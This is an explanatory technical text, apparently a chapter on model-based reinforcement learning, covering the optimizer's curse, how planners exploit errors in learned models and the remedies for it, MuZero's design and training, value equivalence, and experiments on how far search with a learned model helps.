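The program plays D, which has a predicted value of 0.62 but an actual value of 0.45. D is the worst of the four moves, and the program chose it because its value was overestimated the most.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, a paper about business decisions. Even if each estimate is unbiased, the highest one tends to be too high, so people who act on it should expect disappointment. The effect grows with the number of options. If three options are all worth zero and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will be 0.85 on average. With 30 options, about as many as the legal moves in a chess position, the average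 will be 2.04. In a correction to that paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed that the disappointment shrinks when the true values lie further apart. Random errors are then less likely to decide which option has the highest estimate.

A tree search compares far more than 30 continuations. The averaging in Monte Carlo tree search gives some protection, but the search still favours moves with high averages. *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Oren, Spaan and colleagues, 2022) notes that the values in the tree approach those of the best policy *in the model* as the search continues. Where the model is inaccurate, that policy may be arbitrarily bad in reality. More search does not correct the model's errors, and it may find more of them.

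Tian, Wen and Li (2026) observed this in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*. They tested published world models that predict internal features of the camera image that will follow a sequence of actions. Their planner used the cross-entropy method, which is not a tree search. It samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 whose predicted outcomes are closest to the goal, samples new sequences similar to those, and repeats. In a task called Wall, the program has to move through a door between two rooms. After every iteration, the researchers ran the planner's current plan in the true simulator. The success rate peaked at 56% after 11 iterations, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the model predicted that the plans kept getting closer to the goal. In one case it predicted success for a plan that ended on the wrong side of the wall.

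Tian and colleagues tried thirteen combinations of model, task and planner, and the damage varied widely. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, the failure rate was at most 8%, and in two of those it was zero. Limiting the actions to the range found in the training data helped on the Wall task but not on a robot arm task, where the planner found ordinary actions whose combined effect the model mispredicted.

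One remedy is to check whether a plan agrees with the model's predictions. A small network takes two successive predicted states and estimates the total action that would connect them, and the planner penalises plans whose actions don't match the estimate. On the Wall task, this raised success after 30 iterations from 39% to 76%, with almost no extra planning time. But many of the bad plans there exploited position labels in the training data that disagreed with the images. Retraining the model on corrected labels gave 82%, slightly better than changing the planner.

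### Looking less far ahead

The simplest response to an inaccurate model is to plan over a shorter horizon. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, showed that this can produce better plans as well as saving computation. They separate the discount factor that defines the task, γ_eval, from the one used in planning, γ. If the program has *n* observed outcomes for every action in every state and knows the rewards, then with probability at least 1 − δ its loss compared with the best policy is at most

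(γ_eval − γ) / ((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) · R_max + 2R_max / (1 − γ)² · √(log(2|S||A||Π| / δ) / 2n)

R_max is the largest reward, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal under some transition rule, given the rewards and γ. The part before the plus sign is the loss from ignoring distant rewards, and it falls to zero as γ rises to γ_eval. The rest is the loss from the model's errors, and it grows with γ and shrinks with more data. Reducing γ from 0.99 to 0.9 divides the factor 1/(1 − γ)² by 100, but could mean ignoring up to 90 of the 100 points available.

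The count |Π| grows with γ. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward matters, so, barring ties, only one policy can be optimal, whatever the transition rule. As γ approaches 1, almost any policy can be optimal under some transition rule. A longer horizon therefore gives the planner more policies to choose from, and more chances to choose one that looks good only because of an error in the model. Jiang and colleagues compare this to overfitting, in which a flexible statistical model fits the noise in its data.

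They tested the idea on 1,000 random decision problems with ten states and two actions each. The true discount factor was 0.99, but the best one for planning averaged less than 0.65 with 5 to 50 short runs of data, and rose as the data increased. In a larger task, they used UCT, an early form of Monte Carlo tree search, with an accurate simulator but a limited number of simulations. Too few samples from this correct model had much the same effect as a wrong model. A moderate search depth worked best, and the best depth increased as they raised the number of simulations from 5,000 to 100,000.

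A single horizon for the whole task is crude, since a model may be accurate in some states and poor in others. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) describes a method that learns how quickly errors accumulate around each state and sets the horizon accordingly. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found that random actions and simpler policies can have a similar effect to a shorter horizon. Each of these three helps up to a point, but too much of it makes the plan worse. None of these adjustments can recover a benefit that lies beyond the horizon, such as the eventual reward for a sacrifice in chess.

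Janner and colleagues found a way to use short predictions in long tasks. Their program stores the real states it has visited, starts many short rollouts of its learned model from them, and uses the results to train a policy that chooses actions without search. Because each rollout begins from a real state, errors can grow for only a few steps, even if the task lasts 1,000 steps. In a simulated task with a four-legged robot, the method needed 300,000 real steps to match what a leading model-free method achieved in 3 million.

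Experiments with a one-legged hopping robot also varied the rollout length. Gradually increasing it from 1 step to 15 worked best, but single-step rollouts gave much of the benefit. The model was still fairly accurate over 200 steps, yet rollouts of that length trained a worse policy than short ones. Rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate to be useful. The policy did not seem to exploit the model's errors, since its predicted and real returns agreed closely. In other tasks the model tended to underestimate the real returns.

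These results were better than the theory had suggested. The researchers' first bound, taken literally, implied that the best rollout length was zero, so the program should not use its model at all. They could justify short rollouts only after measuring how well the model generalised to new policies.

Short rollouts leave out later rewards, which have to be estimated some other way. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the extreme case, in which a policy trained only on the immediate rewards at the starting states ignores all later consequences. A value function can provide the missing estimate, as it does at the leaves of AlphaZero's search tree, but its errors then replace some of the model's errors.

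### Penalising uncertainty

Another approach lets the program look far ahead but makes it avoid predictions backed by little evidence. Engineers commonly train several models on the same data and measure how much their predictions differ. The planner then subtracts a multiple of this difference from each predicted reward, so a plan that passes through unfamiliar states needs a much higher predicted reward to be chosen. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) interprets these penalties as a softer form of planning for the worst case.

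The penalty's usefulness depends on how accurate the uncertainty estimate is. *Deterministic Uncertainty Propagation for Improved Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that penalties computed from random samples vary so much that they disrupt training. Tian and colleagues found a more basic problem when they tried to tell failing plans from successful ones by how unusual the predicted states looked. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their best result was 0.56 on Wall and 0.63 on the robot-arm task. The planner had already selected plans that the model predicted would succeed, so the bad ones looked normal.

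Oren and colleagues built uncertainty into tree search itself. Ordinary Monte Carlo tree search passes only values back up the tree. Epistemic MCTS also passes back a variance, which measures how uncertain the program is about its estimates because it has seen too little data:

variance at a node = variance of the reward + γ² · variance at the next node

For each move, the program averages the square roots of these variances over all simulations to get an uncertainty σ. It then replaces the average value Q in the selection formula with Q + β·σ. The search favours uncertain moves if β is positive and avoids them if β is negative.

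All the reported tests used a positive β to encourage exploration. In one test, the system had to write short programs in a minimal computer language and received a reward only for a correct one. Epistemic MCTS solved the harder of two problems with far fewer attempts than ordinary AlphaZero. The other test used a grid called Deep Sea, where a single long sequence of moves leads to the reward. Ordinary AlphaZero and MuZero almost never found the reward, but both succeeded with Epistemic MCTS. The AlphaZero versions had exact transition rules in both tests.

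These good results are for exploration, where visiting an uncertain state is useful because the program learns from it. Protecting a plan against a wrong model requires a negative β, which Oren and colleagues propose but do not test.

### Planning for the worst case

A robust planner assumes that the true transition rule lies within some distance of the model's and plans for the worst rule in that range. Dam, Panaganti and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to Monte Carlo tree search in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning*. When their program backs up the value of an action, it uses the lowest expected value that any rule within the permitted distance gives. They prove that the error in the estimate at the root shrinks in proportion to 1/√n after *n* simulations, the same rate as in ordinary search.

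In the clearest test, a gambler tries to reach a target sum through a series of bets. When the model put the chance of winning at 50% or more, ordinary search chose one large bet, which failed badly if the true chance was lower. Robust search made smaller bets and kept some money in reserve. In a test on when to exercise a financial option, ordinary search did well when its model was right, but its return fell from about 5 to almost nothing when prices were much more likely to rise than the model predicted. Robust search earned steadier returns.

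Another test used Frozen Lake, a grid where the program sometimes slips and must reach a goal without falling into a hole. The table gives success rates for ordinary search and for two robust versions, which differ in how they measure the distance between transition rules.

| Search | Model 0.3, true 0.1 | Model 0.3, true 0.3 | Model 0.3, true 0.5 | Model 0.5, true 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15% | 10% | 7% | 3% |
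| Robust (chi-squared) | 55% | 35% | 18% | 8% |
| Robust (Wasserstein) | 58% | 32% | 20% | 10% |

The column headings give the chance of slipping in the model and in the real game. Robust search did much better in every column, but it had a similar advantage when the model was exactly right, so this is weak evidence that it copes with wrong models. When the true chance of slipping was 0.5, all three programs did better with the wrong model than with the correct one, so something other than model error must have limited their performance. A third robust version, which used a different measure of distance, barely improved on ordinary search.

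In all these tests the model had the right structure and one wrong probability. A learned model can be wrong in ways nobody has listed, and an engineer who chooses the permitted distance needs some idea of how wrong it is. The true rule may fall outside the range if the distance is too small, while too large a distance makes the program guard against dangers that don't exist. Dam and colleagues call their formulation "overly conservative".

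### Retraining on the planner's own plans

All these methods plan around a model's errors, but engineers can also try to remove them. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) describes a method for correcting errors that arise because a planner proposes action sequences unlike those in the training data, which lead to states where the model predicts poorly. The method checks where these sequences actually lead, adds the corrected sequences to the training data and retrains the model, so that the data covers the states the planner reaches. Each round requires trying the plans in the real environment or an accurate simulator, and the planner may make new mistakes with the retrained model.

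## How MuZero learns a model to search with

Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero's model to predict rewards, values and a policy prior, but not the next board or screen image. The model therefore has much less to learn than most world models, although nobody can check its predictions by looking at a board.

### Three functions

MuZero consists of three neural networks that learn together:

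s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

**p**ᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

The representation function *h* turns the observations so far into a latent state s⁰, the network's internal representation of the current position. The dynamics function *g* takes a latent state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next latent state. The superscripts count imagined moves, so s³ is the latent state after three imagined moves. The prediction function *f* takes a latent state and gives a policy prior **p** and a value *v*. *f* plays the same role as AlphaZero's network, and *g* replaces the exact simulator.

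In chess the latent state is an 8 × 8 grid, like the board, with 256 numbers for each square. Training does not require those numbers to represent pieces. For Atari games, *h* compresses the last 32 frames and the last 32 actions into a 6 × 6 grid. It needs the actions because pressing a button does not always change the screen. The function *g* receives each action as extra layers on the grid. In Go, for example, a move is a layer of zeros with a 1 where the stone goes.

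The function *g* always gives the same output for the same latent state and action, so the original MuZero cannot represent a dice roll. A later variant, Stochastic MuZero, also models chance events.

### One simulation

MuZero's search follows the same steps as AlphaZero's. Its full selection formula is

score(a) = Q(a) + P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a)) · (c₁ + log((N + c₂ + 1) / c₂))

with c₁ = 1.25 and c₂ = 19,652. The logarithm slowly gives the prior more weight as the search grows. After 800 simulations the factor in the last bracket has risen only from 1.25 to 1.29.

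Suppose the program is playing a maze game such as *Ms. Pacman*, with a discount factor of 0.997. It computes s⁰ from the recent frames and begins a simulation. The formula selects Left, which an earlier simulation tried, so the program looks up the stored reward of 10 points and the stored latent state s¹. At s¹, the formula selects Up, which no simulation has tried there. The program runs *g* on s¹ and Up, which gives a reward of 0 and a latent state s². It then runs *f* on s², which gives a value of 50 and the priors for the next actions.

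Unlike AlphaZero, MuZero has to include rewards collected along the way in its backup. Going Up from s¹ is worth 0 + 0.997 × 50 = 49.9 points. Going Left from the root is worth 10 + 0.997 × 0 + 0.997² × 50 = 59.7 points. If Left already had three visits with an average of 56, this fourth visit raises its average to 56.9.

A value of 56.9 would far outweigh the prior, which cannot exceed 1. MuZero therefore rescales every average using the lowest and highest averages in the tree so far. If those are 40 and 60, Left's value becomes (56.9 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.85. With this rescaling, programmers don't have to tell MuZero the range of possible scores in each game.

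The program doesn't use the real game in any of these steps. It runs *h* once per real move, and *g* and *f* at most once per simulation, so a simulation takes about as much computation as one of AlphaZero's.

### One training example

MuZero plays games using this search and stores the observations, actions, rewards and search results. To train the networks, it picks a position from a stored game and unrolls the model for five steps, feeding *g* the five moves actually played from there. This produces six latent states, s⁰ to s⁵, and *f* makes predictions from each. Training compares these predictions with what happened at the corresponding points in the game.

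The table gives invented numbers for a chess game that White won, with all values from White's side. The last two columns describe the most-visited move at each point.

| Step | Predicted value | Actual result | Squared error | Share of search visits | Prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
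| 3 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.20 |

The loss adds up the errors at all six points:

l = Σₖ [ lʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rᵏ) + lᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vᵏ) + lᵖ(**π**ₜ₊ₖ, **p**ᵏ) ] + c‖θ‖²

Here *u* is the real reward, *z* is the value target, and **π** and the last term mean the same as in AlphaZero's loss. In board games, *z* is the final result, and the reward term drops out because there are no rewards before the end of the game.

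In the example, the model's prediction is worst at step 5. That prediction depends on *h*, five applications of *g*, and *f*, so training adjusts all three. The dynamics function *g* therefore learns to preserve the information about the position that helps predict the result five moves later. Training never compares s⁵ with the latent state that *h* would compute from the real position at step 5.

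Atari games can last for 30 minutes, so MuZero does not wait for the final score. Its value target is the sum of the discounted rewards over the next ten steps plus the discounted value that the search estimates at the tenth. If the program scores only on the third step, for 10 points, and the search estimates a value of 200 at the tenth, the target is 0.997² × 10 + 0.997¹⁰ × 200, or about 204.

The training sequences contain only moves that somebody played, but the search must also evaluate the alternatives, and it sometimes looks more than five moves ahead. In both cases, MuZero relies on *g* to generalise beyond its training.

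### What MuZero still gets from the rules

Schrittwieser and colleagues describe MuZero as needing no knowledge of the rules. Its search needs almost none, but the system still relies on the real game for a good deal.

| Task | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| Next position inside the tree | Exact simulator | Learned model |
| Legal moves at the root | Exact simulator | Real game |
| Legal moves deeper in the tree | Exact simulator | No check |
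| End of the game inside the tree | Search stops and uses the true result | Search may continue, using estimated values |
| Moves and results of training games | Exact simulator | Real game |

At the root, MuZero uses the real game to rule out illegal moves. Deeper in the tree it has no real position to check, so the search can try illegal moves. This rarely matters in practice, because illegal moves never occur in the training games and the network soon learns to give them very low priors.

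The search can also continue past checkmate. To make this harmless, training treats the end of a game as an absorbing state, which no move can leave, so the network learns to keep predicting the same value from there. Every value in MuZero's tree is therefore an estimate, even at the end of a game.

A program with the exact rules also runs every training game. It rejects illegal moves, produces each new position and determines the winner, so all of MuZero's training data come from it. However, MuZero only needs to run the program forwards, without returning to earlier positions.

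The designers also used their knowledge of the rules to choose the inputs. In chess, *h* receives the last 100 positions, compared with 8 in Go and shogi, so that it can predict draws correctly. A player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side (100 positions) without a capture or a pawn move. The designers also encoded chess moves using separate layers for the starting square, the destination and any promotion.

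### Why the model need not reproduce the board

A plan depends on a model only through the rewards and values it predicts. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this idea precise using the Bellman update. For a policy π and any function *v* that assigns a number to each state, the update is

T_π v(s) = expected value of [ r + γ · v(s′) ]

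where *r* is the next reward and s′ the next state under that policy. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and a given set of functions, if they produce the same update for every policy and function in those sets.

Suppose a player must choose between two doors. The left door leads with equal probability to a red room with 10 points or a blue room with nothing. The right door leads to a white room with 4 points. A learned model predicts the right door's outcome correctly but predicts that the left door always leads to a grey room with 5 points. The real game has no grey room, but in both the game and the model, the left door is worth 5 points on average and the right door 4. Every policy therefore has the same value in both, and a planner using either would go left.

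This works because the player has nothing left to decide after seeing the colour of the room. The equivalence also holds only for these prizes. If the organisers put 20 points in the blue room, a model that represented the red and blue rooms would need one correction, but the grey-room model would have to relearn what the left door is worth.

A model has less freedom when it must be right about more policies and functions. In an environment with ten states, two actions and known rewards, a transition model has 180 free numbers. If the model must give the correct updates for five independent functions, under policies that cover both actions, at most 100 of those numbers remain free. With ten independent functions, none remain free, and only the true model meets the requirement.

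When a network is too small to model everything, it helps to let it be wrong about irrelevant things. Grimm and colleagues prove that training such a network to fit the observed transitions as closely as possible can produce a model that gives wrong updates, even when the network could have represented a value-equivalent model.

### Which policies the guarantee covers

A second paper, *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), replaced the arbitrary functions with actual value functions. A model is proper value equivalent for a set of policies if each of those policies has the same value in the model as in the environment. Many different models can satisfy this, even for the set of all policies. In one example, a program walks through a grid of four rooms where diagonal steps are impossible. The researchers found a model full of diagonal steps in which every policy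 still had its correct value.

They prove that the best policy in such a model is also the best in reality if the model is right about every deterministic policy, one that always makes the same choice in the same state. Leaving out even one can break the guarantee, because it might be the only optimal policy. With ten states and two actions there are already 1,024 deterministic policies, and in Go there are far too many for a program to check.

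Under some simplifying assumptions, Grimm and colleagues show that reducing MuZero's loss also reduces an upper bound on the model's value errors, but only for the policy that generated the training games. The theory explains why MuZero's model can ignore the appearance of the board. It does not guarantee that the search will improve the program's play, because the purpose of planning is to find a better policy than the current one.

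Grimm and colleagues tried to narrow this gap by training MuZero's model to also predict the values of its earlier policies. This slightly improved the median score on the 57 Atari games.

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, measured how closely trained models meet the definition of value equivalence. They trained 80 MuZero programs on three tasks without chance: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and the Atari game *Breakout*. They then compared each model's predicted rewards for a sequence of actions with the real rewards. When the actions followed the program's own policy, the error was close to zero over a few steps, but it grew steadily with longer sequences, up to the length of the training unroll (ten steps in the first two tasks and five in *Breakout*). The models were therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policy that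 produced their training data.

The model's predictions were worse for other policies. He and colleagues ranked all possible short action sequences by how likely the program was to choose them, and found larger errors for the unlikely ones. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training also made large errors about the better policies that the same program learned later. With a model like that, the search may find a good plan but misjudge its value.

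The policy prior partly makes up for this weakness. In AlphaZero it saves time by directing the search to promising moves. In MuZero it also keeps the search near the moves the program usually plays, for which the model is most accurate. He et al. confirmed this in the pole task, where replacing the prior with equal probabilities led the search into sequences where the model's errors were larger. They did not test board games, and their results may not carry over to programs trained on millions of games of Go.

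*Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) proves that when the next state is partly random, minimising MuZero's value loss can give the wrong values even if the model has the true transition probabilities. The result does not apply to chess or Go, where each move fully determines the next state.

### A proof for linear control

For one class of problems, researchers have proved that learning a model in MuZero's way leads to nearly optimal decisions. In *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a standard problem in control engineering. A system's state changes according to linear equations with some random noise, and a controller that sees only noisy measurements tries to keep the average cost low. The cost at each step depends on the squares of the state and of the control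 inputs. Engineers can calculate the best controller if they know the equations. The researchers asked whether a program could do nearly as well by learning to predict costs, without reconstructing the measurements.

Tian, Zhang and colleagues' program applies random inputs to the system and records one long run. It learns a latent state by using recent measurements and inputs to predict the total cost over the next several steps, much as MuZero learns by predicting values. It then predicts later costs to learn how the latent state changes, and calculates the best controller for the resulting model. The researchers prove that this controller is close to optimal and derive how the gap depends on the length of the run.

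They also found that such learning can go wrong when the model is trained to predict only one step ahead. Suppose the cost is x² + y². Rotating the axes doesn't change the cost, so the latent states (3, 4) and (4, −3) both cost 25. The model can therefore use one set of axes for the states it starts from and a rotated set for the states it predicts. Its costs would be right for one step but could be wrong when it takes its own output as input. The researchers suggest predicting several steps ahead, as MuZero does with its five-step unrolling, or aligning the axes explicitly.

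The proof assumes that the system is stable without any control, that the inputs can influence every part of the state, and that the costs reveal every part of the state within a limited number of steps. Under these assumptions, random inputs provide all the data the program needs, whereas random play in chess would rarely reach the positions that matter in a strong game. The proof also doesn't involve tree search, so it supports how MuZero learns a model more than how it uses one.

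### Results in board games and Atari

Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero separately for each game and compared it with AlphaZero at 800 simulations per move. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. It did this with a smaller network, using 16 residual blocks per evaluation compared with AlphaZero's 20. AlphaZero's network analyses every new board from scratch, but the researchers suggest that MuZero's latent state may store the results of earlier computation, so that each application of *g* improves the analysis of the position.

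For Atari, researchers usually report a score on which random play counts as 0% and a human tester as 100%:

normalised score = (program − random) / (human − random)

In *Breakout*, random play scores 1.72, the human tester 30.47 and MuZero 864, so MuZero's normalised score is 2,999%. Across the 57 games, its median normalised score was 2,041% and its mean was 4,999%. The previous record holder, a model-free program named R2D2, had a median of 1,921% and a mean of 4,025%. MuZero beat R2D2 in 42 games.

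The median says nothing about how badly a program does in its worst games. MuZero scored below the human tester in six.

| Game | Random play | Human tester | R2D2 | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 0 | 4,753 | 2,061 | 0 |
| *Pitfall* | −229 | 6,464 | 0 | 0 |
| *Venture* | 0 | 1,188 | 1,971 | 0.4 |
| *Private Eye* | 25 | 69,571 | 5,323 | 15,300 |
| *Solaris* | 1,236 | 12,327 | 3,787 | 57 |
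| *Skiing* | −17,098 | −4,337 | −30,022 | −29,968 |

MuZero did worse than random play in *Solaris* and *Skiing*. When the researchers started games from positions that human players had reached, it still scored only 57 points in *Montezuma's Revenge*, and its score in *Pitfall* fell to −801, below the random score of −349.

The way MuZero learns its model probably contributes to the failure in *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player has to make a long series of careful jumps before scoring anything. A program that never scores gets zero reward at every step, so a model that predicts zero everywhere is value equivalent for its policy. The search then has no basis for preferring one action to another. A model trained to predict the screen could at least learn from such games how the character moves. The proof for linear control rules out this situation by assuming that the costs reveal the state.

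It is harder to tell how much of MuZero's success in Atari comes from planning. When the researchers replaced MuZero's training objective with R2D2's and removed the search, the program learned *Ms. Pacman* more slowly and ended with a much lower score. But Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues (2021) matched MuZero's Atari performance with Muesli, a program that chooses actions directly from its policy network, without deep search. Muesli still learns a model, but mainly as an extra training task. Jinke He and colleagues likewise suspect that learning the model helps MuZero largely by improving its policy and value functions. If so, MuZero's Atari results are weaker evidence for planning with a learned model than its Go results are.

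### Later versions

The original MuZero lists every possible action at each node, which is impossible for a robot whose joints can turn to any angle. *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2021) introduced Sampled MuZero, which draws a few actions from the policy at each node and searches only those. Likely actions are drawn more often, so also using the policy's probabilities as the search prior would count those probabilities twice. Sampled MuZero corrects for this by dividing each action's prior by the probability of drawing that action.

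In Go, a version of Sampled MuZero that considered 50 of the 362 possible moves at each node played nearly as well as the full program. In *Ms. Pacman*, considering three of the 18 actions was nearly enough to match full search, but considering two was not. Sampled MuZero also learned to control a simulated human body with 56 controls, using less than a tenth of the experience that earlier methods needed.

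Hubert and colleagues then tested Sampled MuZero on simulated tasks with difficulties common in real machines, such as delays and missing information. It beat three model-free programs on all four tasks at the easy and medium levels. At the hard level it was clearly ahead only in balancing a pole and, by a smaller margin, in walking on two legs. Every program scored between 1.2 and 1.4 on the hard humanoid task, compared with 289 for Sampled MuZero at the easy level.

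Gumbel MuZero addresses the problem that very short searches can make a program play worse. In *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel*, Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022) give an example with three moves whose true values are 0, 0 and 1. The policy network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so a move drawn from the policy is worth 0.2 on average. If a search with two simulations tries the two most likely moves, the program plays one of them and gets 0. This is worse than not searching, and training the network on the result would make the program worse still.

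To fix this, Danihelka and colleagues sample the candidates from the policy without repeats. The program adds a random number from a Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each move's probability and picks the moves with the highest totals. In the example, the two candidates then include the good move 49% of the time. After the search, the program adds a term that increases with the move's value to each candidate's total, and plays the move with the highest result. They prove that if the search evaluates the moves correctly, the chosen move is on average at least as good as one drawn from the policy.

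With more simulations, the program tries the candidate moves in rounds and drops the worse half after each round. A search of 200 simulations might start with 16 moves and spend 50 simulations on each of four rounds. Gumbel MuZero matched the best earlier results in Go, chess and Atari, and did much better than the original MuZero when it had few simulations. Tests on a small Go board used as few as two simulations per move.

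Even with the proof, MuZero still depends on its model, because its evaluations come from its own predictions. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026), which builds on Sampled and Gumbel MuZero, repeats the condition that value estimates must be reliable.

Some recent work gives the latent state more structure. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and colleagues, 2026) describes COMET, which divides each image into objects and represents each with its own set of numbers. COMET predicts how an action will change each object and learns which objects matter for the policy and the value. In eight tasks, including robot manipulation and a shooting game, it had a higher average score early in training than other object-based programs and programs that use a single latent state for the whole scene.

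COMET's loss also has a term that MuZero's lacks, the error in predicting the next state of every object. The model must therefore describe parts of the scene that may not affect the reward. This gives up some of the freedom that value equivalence allows, but the program can learn how objects move before it scores any points. He et al. had suggested that richer training signals of this kind might help a model generalise when data are scarce.

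## How much search a learned model can support

MuZero trains its model on sequences of five moves, but its search can go much deeper. Since a learned model's errors tend to grow with depth, longer searches should eventually stop helping. Researchers have tested this by giving trained programs more time to search, and by replacing the learned model with the exact simulator during search.

### Longer searches than in training

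Schrittwieser and colleagues gave fully trained versions of MuZero and AlphaZero up to 10 seconds per move in Go. Both had trained with 800 simulations per move, which take about 0.1 seconds, so 10 seconds allows roughly 80,000. MuZero matched AlphaZero even in the longest searches. The two programs had trained separately, and MuZero was slightly stronger to begin with, so a small loss from model error might not have shown up. But if the model had become useless after ten moves or so, MuZero would probably have fallen well behind AlphaZero, which searches with the exact rules.

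The same kind of test gave a different result on 57 Atari games, where MuZero had trained with 50 simulations per search. Its average score rose slightly up to about 100 simulations, then levelled off and fell a little in the longest searches. The researchers suggest that the model may be less accurate in Atari than in Go. However, MuZero played well even with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy network. The policy may already have learned most of what it could from search, in which case even a perfect model would add little.

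Two other groups have since repeated the test on different tasks. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained MuZero on eight tasks:

- Go on a 9 × 9 board
- the box-pushing puzzle *Sokoban*
- the Atari games *Ms. Pacman* and *Hero*
- *Minipacman*, a simplified Pac-Man whose mazes can vary
- three simulated bodies: a double pendulum called Acrobot, a running cheetah and a standing humanoid

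In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) used 9 × 9 Go, the five-in-a-row game Gomoku, and three Atari games. They tried longer searches on all of these except Go. Their programs were much smaller than the original MuZero, with two or three residual blocks instead of 16.

| Study | Tasks | Simulations in training | Effect of longer searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schrittwieser and colleagues | Go | 800 | Matched AlphaZero up to about 80,000 |
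| Schrittwieser and colleagues | 57 Atari games | 50 | Small gains up to about 100, then a slight fall |
| Hamrick and colleagues | Seven tasks without Go | 10 to 50 | At 625, a median of 4.7 points below the usual search |
| Guei and colleagues | 9 × 9 Go, Gomoku | 16 | Continued gains |
| Guei and colleagues | *Pong* | 18 | No change |
| Guei and colleagues | *Breakout*, *Ms. Pacman* | 18 | Lower scores after thousands |

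The points in the third row are percentages of the full program's score. Results varied around the median, with scores rising slightly in Acrobot and *Sokoban* as simulations increased but falling in *Minipacman*. Longer searches helped in board games but had little effect or did some harm elsewhere.

### Searching with the exact simulator

If model errors limit these searches, an exact simulator should remove the limit. Hamrick and colleagues tested this by letting their trained programs search in the real game, while the networks still supplied the priors and values. More simulations tended to help in every task except *Hero*, but the gains were small. The programs' median improvement over ordinary MuZero was about 2 points, whether they ran 25, 125 or 625 simulations. At 625 simulations, they scored very roughly 7 points higher with the exact simulator than with the learned model. Most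 of the programs had little left to gain from searching, even with perfect predictions.

*Ms. Pacman* was an exception. Its score more than doubled with 625 simulations in the real game, which suggests that the learned model had been limiting the search. Part of the gain was unfair, though, because the real game tracks when the ghosts will stop being edible, which a player who sees only the last few frames cannot know. Hamrick and colleagues warn that a realistic model could not achieve as much.

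He and colleagues made a similar comparison but found that the learned model seriously limited the search. They used their small MuZero programs for balancing a pole (Cart Pole), landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and playing *Breakout*. To isolate the model's contribution, they removed the value function from the search and estimated each new node's value by playing random actions inside the model. These playouts could reach up to 16 steps ahead in Cart Pole, 128 in Lunar Lander and 32 in *Breakout*. They ran the search once with the policy prior and once with equal priors for all actions.

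| Task | Learned model with the policy prior | Learned model with equal priors |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Better than the policy alone | Worked partly, far worse than with the exact simulator |
| Lunar Lander | Better than the policy alone | Failed completely |
| *Breakout* | No better than the policy alone | Failed completely |

In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, searching with the exact simulator improved on the policy by much more than searching with the model did.

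The difference between the two studies probably comes from the playouts. He and colleagues made the model predict every reward for dozens of steps instead of using the value function, although it had been trained to predict only five or ten steps ahead. This measures the model well, but it exaggerates how much the model's errors would hurt MuZero in normal use. In normal use, search with the learned model did substantially better than the policy alone throughout training on all three tasks, although some of that gain may have come from the value function. The experiments are also small, and nobody has repeated them on a program trained at the scale of the original MuZero.

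### The policy prior as a guard against errors

The policy prior made the difference between success and complete failure in Lunar Lander. With an exact simulator, a bad prior mostly wastes time, and a longer search can make up for it. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, replacing the prior with equal probabilities hurt search more in the learned model than in the exact simulator, and adding simulations made up for the damage only slowly. He and colleagues think this happens because, without the prior, the search spends much of its time on unlikely actions, for which the model is less accurate.

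The value function has the same weakness, as Hamrick and colleagues found when they replaced Monte Carlo tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action at one depth before going deeper. Their version ignored the prior, passed the highest value up the tree instead of an average, and chose the action with the highest value at the end. Performance collapsed with any amount of this search, even with the exact simulator.

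In *Sokoban*, the player has five possible actions, so a search of five simulations tries each one once and picks the one whose next position has the highest value. All five positions were correct, yet this worked much worse than following the policy, so the fault must lie in the value function. Hamrick and colleagues think its estimates are inaccurate for positions that follow unlikely actions, because the program rarely visited such positions in training. Picking the highest value makes the problem worse because it favors positions whose values are overestimated, an effect known as the optimizer's curse.

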